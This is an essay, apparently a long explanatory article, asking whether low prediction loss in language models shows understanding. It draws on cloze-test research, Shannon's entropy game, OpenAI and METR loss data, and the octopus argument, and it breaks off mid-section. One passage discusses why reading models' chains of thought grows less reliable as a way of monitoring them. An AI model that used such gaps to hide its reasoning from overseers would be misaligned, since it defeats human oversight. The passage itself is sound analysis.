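# Does strong next-word prediction show understanding? What the debate over cloze tests implies for language models

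## Cloze tests, next-word prediction and what is meant by understanding

A cloze test is a passage with words removed for the reader to restore. Schools and researchers have used it since the 1950s, at first to judge how hard a text is and later to judge how well a person reads or knows a foreign language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from a similar exercise. Their developers train them on an enormous amount of text, adjusting them step by step to give higher probability to the words that come next. Language testers have disputed for half a century whether success at filling gaps shows comprehension or only a feel for the words around the gap, and there is now the same dispute about language models.

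### Taylor's procedure

Wilson Taylor of the University of Illinois proposed the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure readability. The readability formulas of the day used features such as sentence length and the number of hard words, and Taylor noticed that they rated Gertrude Stein's books as much easier than expected. In his procedure, the tester instead removes words from a passage at regular intervals, asks a group of people to fill them in, and counts how many they get right. Taylor likened this to "throwing all potential readability influences in a pot" and sampling the result (quoted in Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026, *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*).

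The word "cloze" comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Taylor thought that readers complete sentences in a similar way. Given "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", almost anyone supplies "ducks". Taylor's explanation, quoted in McKamey's *Getting Closure on Cloze* (2006), was that the reader must "guess what the mutilated sentence means as a whole". This amounts to a claim that filling a gap takes understanding, but Taylor never tested it. McKamey did, by giving nine tests to 48 learners of English. Their grammar and reading scores predicted their cloze scores, but their scores on closure tests, which ask people to recognise incomplete pictures and the like, did not. Forty-eight people is a small sample for nine tests, but an earlier study of native speakers had also found the link between closure and cloze scores too weak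 to support Taylor's account, so the name is probably best taken as a metaphor.

The standard test uses a passage of about 300 words. The tester leaves the first and last sentences whole, picks a random starting point in the second sentence, and from there removes every fifth, seventh or twelfth word, whatever it is. This method, called fixed-ratio deletion, is used so that the blanks fall on each kind of word about as often as it appears in the text. In his reading notes on Taylor's 1953 paper, Andy Matuschak quotes Taylor's contrast with ordinary sentence-completion exams, whose setters choose the missing words in advance to test particular points of knowledge.

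Later testers went back to choosing which words to remove, a method called rational deletion. They choose each word for what it is meant to test, for instance a word that a reader can restore only by looking back to an earlier sentence. This lets them target a particular ability rather than sample the text, as a fixed-ratio test does, but the test then depends on their being right about what each gap requires.

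Cloze tests made by the same mechanical rule can differ widely in reliability, the consistency with which they separate stronger from weaker candidates. Brown (1998), in *An EFL Readability Index*, took 50 passages from randomly chosen books in a Florida public library, removed every twelfth word until each had 30 gaps, and gave them to 2,298 Japanese university students. Reliability averaged 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, and ranged from 0.17 to 0.87 across the passages.

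Exact-word scoring of a cloze test credits only the author's own word, while acceptable-word scoring credits any word that fits. Taylor and others judged exact-word scoring almost as good for native speakers and much less work, but it frustrates language learners, who lose marks for sensible answers. In a 2011 study reviewed by Špetla and Foltýnek, O'Toole and King found that acceptable-word scoring surprisingly favoured the ablest students, presumably because they know more words. Testers can instead offer a choice of answers at each gap, a format called maze. This is easier, and it probably tests only recognition, since candidates no longer have to produce a word.

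Taylor soon began using cloze tests to assess readers as well as texts. If "readable" means "understandable", Taylor argued in 1956, then "the scores that measure readability should measure comprehension too". Scores can be averaged over many readers to describe a passage, or over many gaps to describe one reader. *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* (Taylor, 1956) listed intelligence and knowledge among the things the method could indicate, and *"Cloze" Readability Scores as Indices of Individual Differences in Comprehension and Aptitude* (Taylor, 1957) compared "easy", "hard" and "any" versions of the test for assessing readers. Air Force trainees who did well on cloze passages also did well on comprehension tests and on an intelligence test. Hermann Ebbinghaus had already used a gap-filling task to measure intellectual ability in 1897.

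The drawback of this double use is that a cloze score depends on both the reader (or group of readers) and the text, so it changes when either does. Ronald Carver, a critic whom Brown quotes, called cloze "a rubber yardstick" for this reason.

### Shannon's guessing game and prediction loss

The closest thing cloze tests and language models have to a common ancestor is a guessing game that Claude Shannon described in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon wanted to measure how predictable written English is to a reader, and he used human players because every speaker has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language". The player guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the right answer, then guesses the second, and so on, with the text so far in view. Spaces count as a letter, which makes 27 symbols. In one game the player guessed 89 of 129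 symbols correctly on the first try. The errors clustered at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought can branch in more ways.

In a second version, the player keeps guessing each letter until it is right, and the experimenter records the number of tries. One player guessed 79 of 102 symbols on the first try and needed more than five tries for only eight. Shannon pointed out that a perfect twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the whole passage from these numbers. Since most of the numbers are 1, they can be transmitted in fewer bits than the letters, so good prediction makes good compression possible.

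What Shannon was after is the entropy of English, the average uncertainty about the next letter for someone who knows the preceding ones and the true probabilities. With N − 1 letters known it is

F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

where b runs over all blocks of N − 1 letters and j over the letters that might follow. The unit is the bit. People cannot report these probabilities. They can only rank the candidates by guessing, so Shannon worked out what the ranks allow one to infer, which is an upper and a lower bound. With no letters known the bounds were 4.03 and 3.19 bits per letter. With 100 letters known they had fallen to 1.3 and 0.6, as if the player were hesitating among roughly two letters instead of 27. Most of English, letter by letter, is redundant, and a good part of that redundancy appears only over long stretches. Taylor saw the connection early: one of the uses claimed for cloze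 in 1956 was to gauge the entropy of prose.

A language model plays this game with two changes. It predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible token at once, so that nobody has to infer anything from ranks. For a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, the prediction loss is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, change the sign, and average over the text. Certainty in the right token costs nothing. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Engineers also call the quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity, because perplexity is simply

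perplexity = e^L

A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of 20, the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

Like a cloze score, a language model's loss depends partly on the text. Over a long text, it equals the text's entropy plus a penalty for every departure of the model's probabilities from the true ones, and neither part can be calculated from the loss alone. Two models' losses are comparable if they are measured on the same text in the same units, but a loss on legal contracts is not comparable with a loss on poetry.

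### The same gap in three tasks

Some models train on a masked-word task, which resembles Taylor's cloze test more closely than next-word prediction does. Developers hide some tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. An automatic procedure then traces any error back through the model and slightly adjusts its internal settings. The differences between cloze tests, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction affect what a score can show.

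| | Cloze test | Masked-word task | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in view | Both sides of the gap | Usually both sides | Only what comes before |
| Response | One word | A probability for each candidate token | A probability for each candidate token |
| Gaps | Every nth word, or words the tester picks | A sample of tokens, or words the tester picks | Every token |
| Usual score | Share of gaps restored | Loss, or share restored | Loss averaged over the text |

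In the passage "Ana dropped the vase. Her father swept ___ the pieces and asked who had broken the ___", the missing words are "up" and "vase". The probabilities that follow are invented for illustration.

The first gap can be filled from the words around it. Someone who sees "the pieces" after the gap might give "up" a probability of 0.9, with or without the sentence about Ana. A next-word predictor has only the text up to "Her father swept", where "the" and "his" are also plausible, and might give "up" only 0.3. The losses are 0.1 and 1.2 nats. This difference comes from the words available to each predictor and has nothing to do with comprehension.

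The second gap is different. Without the first sentence, "plate", "window" or "cup" would fit just as well, and the predictor might give "vase" a probability of 0.05, a loss of 3.0 nats. With the first sentence, it might give "vase" a probability of 0.9, a loss of 0.1 nats. Combining the two sentences removes almost all of the loss on that word.

Averaging the loss over all the words hides most of this difference. The second sentence has 13 words. If the other twelve have a loss of 2 nats each, the average loss on the sentence is 2.08 nats for a predictor that ignores the first sentence and 1.85 for one that uses it, or perplexities of 8.0 and 6.4. That difference is still visible, but it shrinks to 0.003 nats if a text contains only one such word in a thousand. A cloze tester can choose to test only the word that shows whether the reader used the context, whereas the usual average loss gives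 that word the same weight as every "the".

When a tester removes words at a fixed ratio, the choice of gaps depends on luck. Removing every ninth word, beginning with the eighth, produces the two gaps above. Starting one word earlier removes "swept" and "the" instead, and a reader could restore both from the second sentence alone.

Scores also depend on the form of the answer. If the original word in the last gap is "vase", a person who writes "ornament" scores zero under the exact-word rule. A model that gives "vase" a probability of 0.6 and "ornament" 0.3 loses only about half a nat. To get something like a distribution from people, researchers have to ask many of them. The share who supply a given word in a gap is its cloze probability. One scoring rule for language learners, clozentropy, is close to the way engineers score models. The tester first gives the passage to native speakers,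 then weights each learner's answer on a logarithmic scale by how many native speakers gave it. Clozentropy never became common because it took too much work.

The direction of prediction seems to matter little by itself. Shannon had a player guess a passage backwards, each time naming the letter before those already known. This felt much harder, yet the player got 66 of 101 letters on the first try, compared with 70 going forwards. In theory, the entropy is the same in both directions. The cloze reader's advantage comes from seeing the text on both sides of the gap at once.

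### What it means to understand a text

Restoring "vase" is good evidence that a reader used the first sentence but weaker evidence that the reader understood it, because simply repeating the last breakable thing mentioned would produce the same word. Someone who understood the passage would also infer, without being told, that Ana is the answer to the father's question and that he probably did not see it happen, since he has to ask.

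Psychologists of reading have terms for this difference. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson distinguish the textbase, which is the meaning a text actually expresses, from the situation model, which is a mental model of the state of affairs the text describes. Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch originally defined the situation model in a 1983 book, quoted by Gernsbacher, as covering "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation, a text is about". Kintsch and Rawson illustrate the distinction with two sentences about the valves of the heart. A reader with only a correct textbase could recite the sentences and say that they concern valves, but could not work out how the heart functions. To do that, the reader has to combine what the sentences say with knowledge of where the chambers lie.

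A 1972 experiment by John Bransford and colleagues shows that people store situations. People listened to sentences such as "Three turtles rested on a floating log, and a fish swam beneath them". Many listeners later believed, wrongly, that they had heard "beneath it", meaning the log. Other listeners heard the same sentence with the turtles "beside" the log, and rarely made this mistake. The change from "them" to "it" is the same in both cases, but when the turtles are on the log, a fish beneath them is also beneath the log, so the sentence describes the same scene with either word. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, take this as evidence that the listeners remembered the layout but not the words.

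Zwaan and Radvansky also give an example that is relevant to filling gaps across sentences. Two Danish fishmongers come to blows, one of them has a cousin in prison, he also has a wife, the wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence connects to the one before, but the text as a whole describes nothing in particular. Linking neighbouring sentences is therefore necessary but not sufficient for understanding.

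On the working definition that follows from this research, understanding a text means building a connected representation of what it says that supports inferences the text does not spell out. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and experimenters can look for signs of it. The definition leaves open whether such a representation is enough for meaning. Kintsch and Rawson note that situation models often draw on imagery, emotion and personal experience, and some philosophers and linguists hold that words mean nothing to a system that has no such contact with the things they stand for. Others think that the right internal structure is enough, wherever it came from.

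### Why a good score needs an argument

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. One cannot determine it from the score alone. The early case for cloze as a reading test rested on correlations. Two studies that McKamey reviews each found a correlation of 0.80 between cloze scores and reading comprehension. But one of them also found 0.82 with dictation, the other found 0.71 with listening, and both found about 0.6 with grammar and with vocabulary. Cloze scores correlated with all of these abilities, so the correlations give little reason to single out one of them as what cloze measures.

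John Oller and Christine Conrad, who ran one of those studies in 1971, concluded that cloze measures general proficiency, and they defended the use of tests that call on "little-understood skills". McKamey objects that nobody can validate a test for any purpose without knowing which skills it requires. Both have a point, but about different uses of the test. A college that wants to sort students into classes needs only a score that predicts how they will do. Anyone who says that the score shows comprehension is making a claim about how the student arrived at the answers, and correlation alone can't support that claim. Likewise, if a language model's loss predicts its results on other tasks, that alone doesn't show that the model understands what it reads.

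The missing argument has to rule out easier ways to reach the same answer. For the vase passage, that means showing that people who cannot see the first sentence fail at the last gap, and that those who can see it are doing more than repeating a noun. Readers may also fill gaps from prior knowledge. In one study that Zwaan and Radvansky describe, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54 per cent of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42 per cent. A cloze test on a soccer passage would presumably make the younger children seem better readers than they are. Špetla and Foltýnek also warn against assuming that evidence from one kind of cloze test, or one population, holds for another. They suggest asking which aspects of comprehension a particular version targets instead of whether "cloze" measures comprehension at all.

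In 1979 Kintsch himself wrote, with Douglas Vipond, that cloze measures the statistical redundancy of a text, "a far cry from its comprehensibility", so that gibberish with predictable local patterns would score higher than a well-organised text with less predictable ones. Brown quotes the passage and replies with an experiment in which scores dropped when the sentences of a text were out of order. Following the reading theorists Kenneth Goodman and Frank Smith, Brown also suggests that readers use redundancy to predict what is coming whenever they read. If so, even a test of nothing but prediction would measure something that readers do in order to understand.

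## The case that better prediction means more understanding

The reading theorists saw prediction as a part of reading. Several people who build large language models go further and argue that, past a certain point, nothing can predict text well without understanding what it is about. If they are right, a falling prediction loss is a sign of growing understanding.

### The last page of a detective novel

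Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, gave the argument its best-known form. An interviewer on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2022) asked him why GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word, should "seem to understand so many things". He gave his clearest answer in March 2023, in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. His example was a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters and clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that the culprit is ___. If a model that has never seen the book gives the right name a high probability, it must have got the name from the clues.

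This gap is harder to fill than the one that "vase" fills, because all the suspects' names are in the book and copying an earlier noun doesn't help. With ten suspects, a predictor that knows only their names has a loss of 2.3 nats on the missing word, and one that gives the culprit a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1. But this thought experiment slightly overstates how much understanding the prediction requires. Many readers of detective novels guess the culprit from the habits of the genre, such as that the first suspect is rarely guilty, and would do better than one in ten without solving the case.

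The argument rests mostly on what it takes to predict ordinary words. In the talk *Intuitions on language models*, Wei (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, described next-word prediction on large data as "massively multi-task learning". In one of Wei's examples, "On weekends, Dartmouth students like to ___", the model has to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary, from "aardvark" to "zucchini". To do well, it needs enough grammar to expect a verb and enough knowledge of students to favour "drink" or "study". Elsewhere in the training text, the next word completes a sum, a translation or a legal argument. Nobody sets these as separate tasks, but getting better at any of them lowers the average loss, so training pushes the model to improve at all of them.

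A model can lower its loss a long way by learning which words are common and which tend to follow which. According to this argument, most of the remaining loss is then on words that depend on facts, on reasoning or on what happened earlier in the text, so further progress has to come from predicting those words better. This claim about text could be wrong in two ways. There may always be more shortcuts to find, and some of the remaining loss can't be removed by any amount of understanding, since even a reader who fully understands a novel can't predict what name the novelist will give a new character.

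### Prediction as compression

The same people often put the argument in terms of compression. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains that if a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record that token. For example, "vase" takes 4.3 bits at a probability of 0.05 but only 0.15 bits at 0.9. The total for a text is the sum of the bits for its tokens, and the average per token is the model's prediction loss, measured in bits instead of nats.

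A method called arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of this ideal on a long text. The sender and receiver have identical copies of the model, like Shannon's pair of identical players, but use probabilities instead of guesses. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. The sender keeps the actual token's share, divides it among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the last interval is the product of all the probabilities, and any number inside it identifies the text. The better the model predicted, the wider the interval, and the fewer digits it takes to write down such a number. The receiver runs the same model to recover the tokens from the number.

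Prediction and compression are equivalent, but the equivalence alone is not evidence of understanding, because it only restates the loss in another unit. It does help explain why a good predictor might learn rules. In a text of a million correct additions, a compressor that only tracks which digits are common needs bits to encode every answer, while one that can add needs almost none. The rule for addition is far shorter than the list of answers, so a search for the shortest description should find the rule. In an August 2023 lecture, Sutskever extended this idea to learning in general, arguing that a good enough compressor, given two bodies of data together, will use whatever they have in common to shorten both.

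A large model could, however, memorize the list. Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, compared the training objective to a closed-book exam on reciting passages of the internet from their first few words. Models are very good at this. They can recite the cryptographic hashes of common numbers, which are strings of characters with no pattern to understand.

Developers guard against this by measuring the loss on held-out text, which the model has never seen. The compression argument can also be set up to avoid the problem. Suppose the sender encodes each stretch of text before the model trains on it, and sender and receiver then both train their copies on that stretch. The receiver can rebuild the model along the way and never needs a copy of the finished one. The length of the message is the sum of the model's losses on each stretch before it trained on that stretch, so memorising a passage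 shortens the message only if the passage comes up again.

To compress text well in this sense, a model must learn something that generalises, but that need not be thinking. As Karpathy observed, demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A model will also predict new text better if it has learned more facts, or more about the habits of a certain kind of writer.

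### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, is the fullest current statement of the case. Pachocki argues that modern AI only looks like a collection of techniques for particular abilities, and that most of these techniques are "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, the training of a compressor or predictor on a very large body of text. He therefore proposes using perplexity to compare developers' models and set safety standards. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the rival company Anthropic, explains that laboratories would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Much of this plan would depend on what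 a loss figure means.

OpenAI tested its base models, which are trained only to predict text, on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The most recent models are below 0.8, and the chart marks groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

The post uses "perplexity" and "cross-entropy loss" almost interchangeably, but a perplexity cannot be lower than 1, so a figure of 0.76 has to be its logarithm. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, confirms that it is the natural logarithm, averaged over tokens, so the figures are in nats per token. The perplexities are about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 at the level of the mathematics, which means that the typical probability the model gave the right token rose from 0.37 to 0.47. These perplexities would be low for prose, but code is repetitive,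 and much of any program is brackets and names that have already appeared.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to data from 13 models, leaving out a newer internal one (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The lines show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and is between four and ten according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

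The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR overlooked the most mundane explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and a model that appeared around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research. On this account, the steep part of OpenAI's curve largely reflects delayed progress. That seems quite plausible, and it fits a METR finding that Techkoll reports. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

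### Comparing losses

Pachocki wants a measure that can compare models from different developers, and the published figures can't yet do that. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, but points out that scores change with the data, the training and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Suppose two models each need 200 nats in total to predict the same file. If one model's tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses are 0.8 and 1.0 nats per token, although they predicted the file equally well.

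This could affect OpenAI's curve, because the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer makes fewer, longer tokens and OpenAI didn't correct for it, the later models look worse than they are. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Anthropic's curve comes from different text, so nobody can compare the two directly. A laboratory can still compare its own models with one another, and limits of the kind Kaplan describes would require only that at first.

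As with the vase, the average doesn't show which tokens account for the improvement. Between GPT-4 and the level of the mathematics, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. Every token could have become slightly easier to predict. Equally, the loss on one token in twenty could have fallen from 4 nats to 1 while the rest stayed the same, and those tokens might be exactly the ones that depend on what a distant part of the program does. The second pattern would be much better evidence of understanding.

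### When loss and ability part ways

The main evidence for treating the curve as a measure of intelligence is that loss and ability improved together. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity doesn't measure success at tasks, yet still finds it "fascinating" how well it tracks models' performance in practice. But the correlation comes from one company's models on one kind of text, and it covers four years in which nearly everything else about the models was improving too. Two quantities that both improve over such a period will correlate whether or not they are connected. The early case for cloze tests had a similar weakness, because cloze scores correlated with dictation scores as well as reading scores.

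The two times when one quantity changed pace and the other didn't are more informative. These changes were in opposite directions.

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly moved in the years after GPT-4, yet the models became far more capable. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score rose by 14 points a year, against 6 for models without reasoning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

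Then, in 2026, the loss began to fall steeply, but neither the index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching break. METR's researchers had expected one because they think log-perplexity probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. Techkoll reports that in December 2026 three of them, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a hypothesis that models may differ both in how well they predict and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indexes let models write at length, so gains of the second kind can raise scores without changing the loss. Another possibility is that the mismatch comes from the choice of scale, since points on such an index have no natural size and a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

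The two episodes show that a model's loss is a poor guide to its abilities over a year or two, even within one company, though neither shows that prediction is irrelevant.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two influences using models that anyone can download. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, the largest with about a trillion parameters. For each, Ivanov measured the loss of the underlying base model on text newer than anything in its training data, corrected for the tokenizer, and fitted

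capability score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

The fit accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. This means that, of two models whose base models predict text equally well, the one released a year later scores about 7 points higher. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that gain remains when the loss is held fixed.

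The study also answers one of Ord's criticisms, that code makes recent models look better because developers now train them on more of it. Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and a mixture of other text. The sample is small, though, and the release date is a proxy for anything that changed over those 18 months, including developers' efforts to do well on the benchmarks in the index. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

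A footnote in the same post gives a good counterexample to any strict link between prediction and understanding. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing one a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is otherwise. So even if low loss requires understanding, a model with high loss may have it too.

### Did prediction create the ability?

The systems behind the 2026 mathematical results, shown at 0.76 on OpenAI's chart, had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. They also reasoned at length before answering, so the results were not the work of a base model continuing a text. The loss on the chart reflects neither the reinforcement learning nor the reasoning. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning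 stage. In a passage that Techkoll reports, Kaplan adds that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss, and that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable.

In the essay *An Alien Mind*, published two months before the perplexity post, Pachocki (2026) wrote that "a lot of the model's capability" comes from its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out. But Pachocki traced the ability to reason this way to pretraining, writing that in 2023 reasoning training began "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". According to The Decoder, Pachocki had earlier told the journal *Nature* that pretraining similarly builds a "world model" and that a later phase makes use of it. Raschka divides the work in a similar way, with pretraining supplying the knowledge, later training giving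 the model access to it, and the software around the model letting the model apply it.

There is good reason to think Pachocki's claim is at least partly true. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. If a model never solves a problem, there is no success to reward, and it learns nothing from trying. But this only shows that pretraining is a precondition for reinforcement learning, which is a weaker claim than Pachocki's. Similarly, a child has to know single-digit products before learning long multiplication, but the lessons in long multiplication do more than draw out what the child learned from the times tables.

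A new proof from a model is evidence of what the model learned by predicting text if later training only draws out abilities it already had. The evidence is much weaker if later training builds those abilities.

Researchers could test whether reinforcement learning unlocked an ability the base model already had or created a new one by letting the base model try the same problem many times. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a thousand. "Unlocking" is a fair word if reinforcement learning raises that rate to nine in ten, but not if the base model fails a million times and the trained model succeeds regularly. The number of attempts needs a limit because a language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some tiny probability, so even a model without the ability would eventually produce any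 proof. The problems should also require proofs that a computer can check, since a model can guess a short numerical answer by luck.

A more direct test would take base models from several points in one pretraining run, so that they differ in loss but not in design, and give each of them several different amounts of the same reinforcement learning. On Pachocki's view, a model's loss should limit its abilities, and extra reinforcement learning should bring the model closer to that limit but not past it. If abilities instead keep growing with reinforcement learning at every level of loss, later training is creating some of them. Ivanov's regression is the closest existing test, but it compares finished products from different companies, and its result fits either view, as does the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

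A remark about monitoring gives Pachocki's view some support. *An Alien Mind* lists reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought to check their behaviour. One is that, with better pretraining, the models become, in Pachocki's words, "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". This is bad news for anyone who wants to monitor models, so it is hardly a boast, and it is what one would expect if better prediction itself makes models more capable. The evidence would be stronger if it included numbers and compared only base models, because reinforcement learning may also improve the answers that a model gives without writing out its reasoning.

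The hardest test of loss as a measure of understanding would be to predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's chart in a comment reproduced by Don't Worry About the Vase, writing that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the vertical axis. Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but forecasting general strength is different from forecasting that a model will be able to prove new theorems at a loss of 0.76 and not at 0.85. OpenAI added the mathematics to the chart after the fact. If a laboratory correctly predicted, before training its next base model, what the model would be able to do at a loss of 0.70, the case for loss as a measure of understanding would be much stronger than any curve has made it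 so far.

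## The case that prediction can be strong without understanding

Critics of the idea that good prediction requires understanding make two claims, often without distinguishing them. The first is that text alone cannot supply meaning, so a model that learned only from text would not understand what it reads, even if it predicted perfectly. The second is that a model can predict well by using shortcuts, which have little to do with what the text describes and fail when the task changes. The second claim is about particular models, so an experiment can support it for one and refute it for another.

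### The octopus

Two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out the claim about meaning most fully. They start from definitions. Form is whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may want to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use e to convey i. To understand e is to recover i from it.

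Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus, which knows no English and cannot see the islands, taps the cable and gradually learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but its reply, "Cool idea, great job!", is convincing because B used to say that to similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

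The argument concludes first that the octopus does not understand. It has seen only forms, which carry no signal of the intents behind them, so no amount of them will teach it the relation M, and by definition it lacks understanding. The argument also concludes that the octopus must eventually give itself away, because people always have new things to say and it "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to keep up the pretence.

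The prediction about behaviour now looks wrong. Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible answers to such requests. The weak step was the assumption that a system without meaning can only memorise, when it can also learn rules that apply to sentences it has never seen.

The conclusion about meaning can still hold despite this, in either of two ways. One is that today's models have learned from more than form. The argument covers only systems that train on predicting strings, and Bender and Koller accept that pictures, for example, could supply some meaning. Many leading models now learn from images and from feedback on their answers, so the strict argument does not apply to them. Bender and Koller also discuss collections of computer code, which include tests that pair a program's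 inputs with its correct outputs. They allow that a learner could get some meaning from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. It is unclear why the learner would need that help, since predicting the correct output already takes some working out of what the program does.

The other way to defend the claim is to deny that good answers require meaning. Bender and Koller argue that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, that would show that translation does not require understanding. This position is consistent, but it means that no performance could count against the claim, which then depends entirely on how meaning is defined.

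### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject this definition because they think the octopus argument assumes, without showing it, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even an ordinary object like a postage stamp doesn't have to look like the typical example. A country could make its stamps of clear glass or sell them as codes, and people would still call them stamps, because the sender pays for one and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

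According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies largely in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". A purer case is the physics equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use it could say very little about what a force ultimately is.

People with these concepts wrote the text that models learn from, so the text contains traces of the relations between them. The octopus would then have part of the meaning of "coconut" and lack another part, such as what a coconut looks like. The missing part may be small. Piantadosi and Hill cite one study in which a model trained only on text learned much about which colours are close to one another, and another in which language models needed only a few examples linking words to things to match the rest. If that holds generally, an octopus that had seen a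 handful of labelled objects could soon work out which object is a coconut.

Another reply accepts that words must refer to things but denies that the speaker must have had contact with those things. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) that language models may inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. However, learning from a community's writing may not be enough to make a model a member of that community.

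According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the researchers in the field who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that language is the totality of texts, and so dismisses the demand for "grounded meaning" as a requirement of the critics' own theories. Like the octopus argument, this settles the question by definition, but it gives the opposite answer.

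The psychologists' definition of understanding avoids some of this, because a system could build a connected representation of what a text says, and draw inferences from it, whether or not its words refer to anything. But no argument about definitions can show that training on prediction produces such a representation. Piantadosi and Hill call this an empirical question, and they are optimistic. They compare it to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which is possible because gravity produced the movement.

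### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Three years later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues tried almost exactly this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

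Kepler could also predict orbits very precisely. Newton's advance was a law that explained them and applied to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

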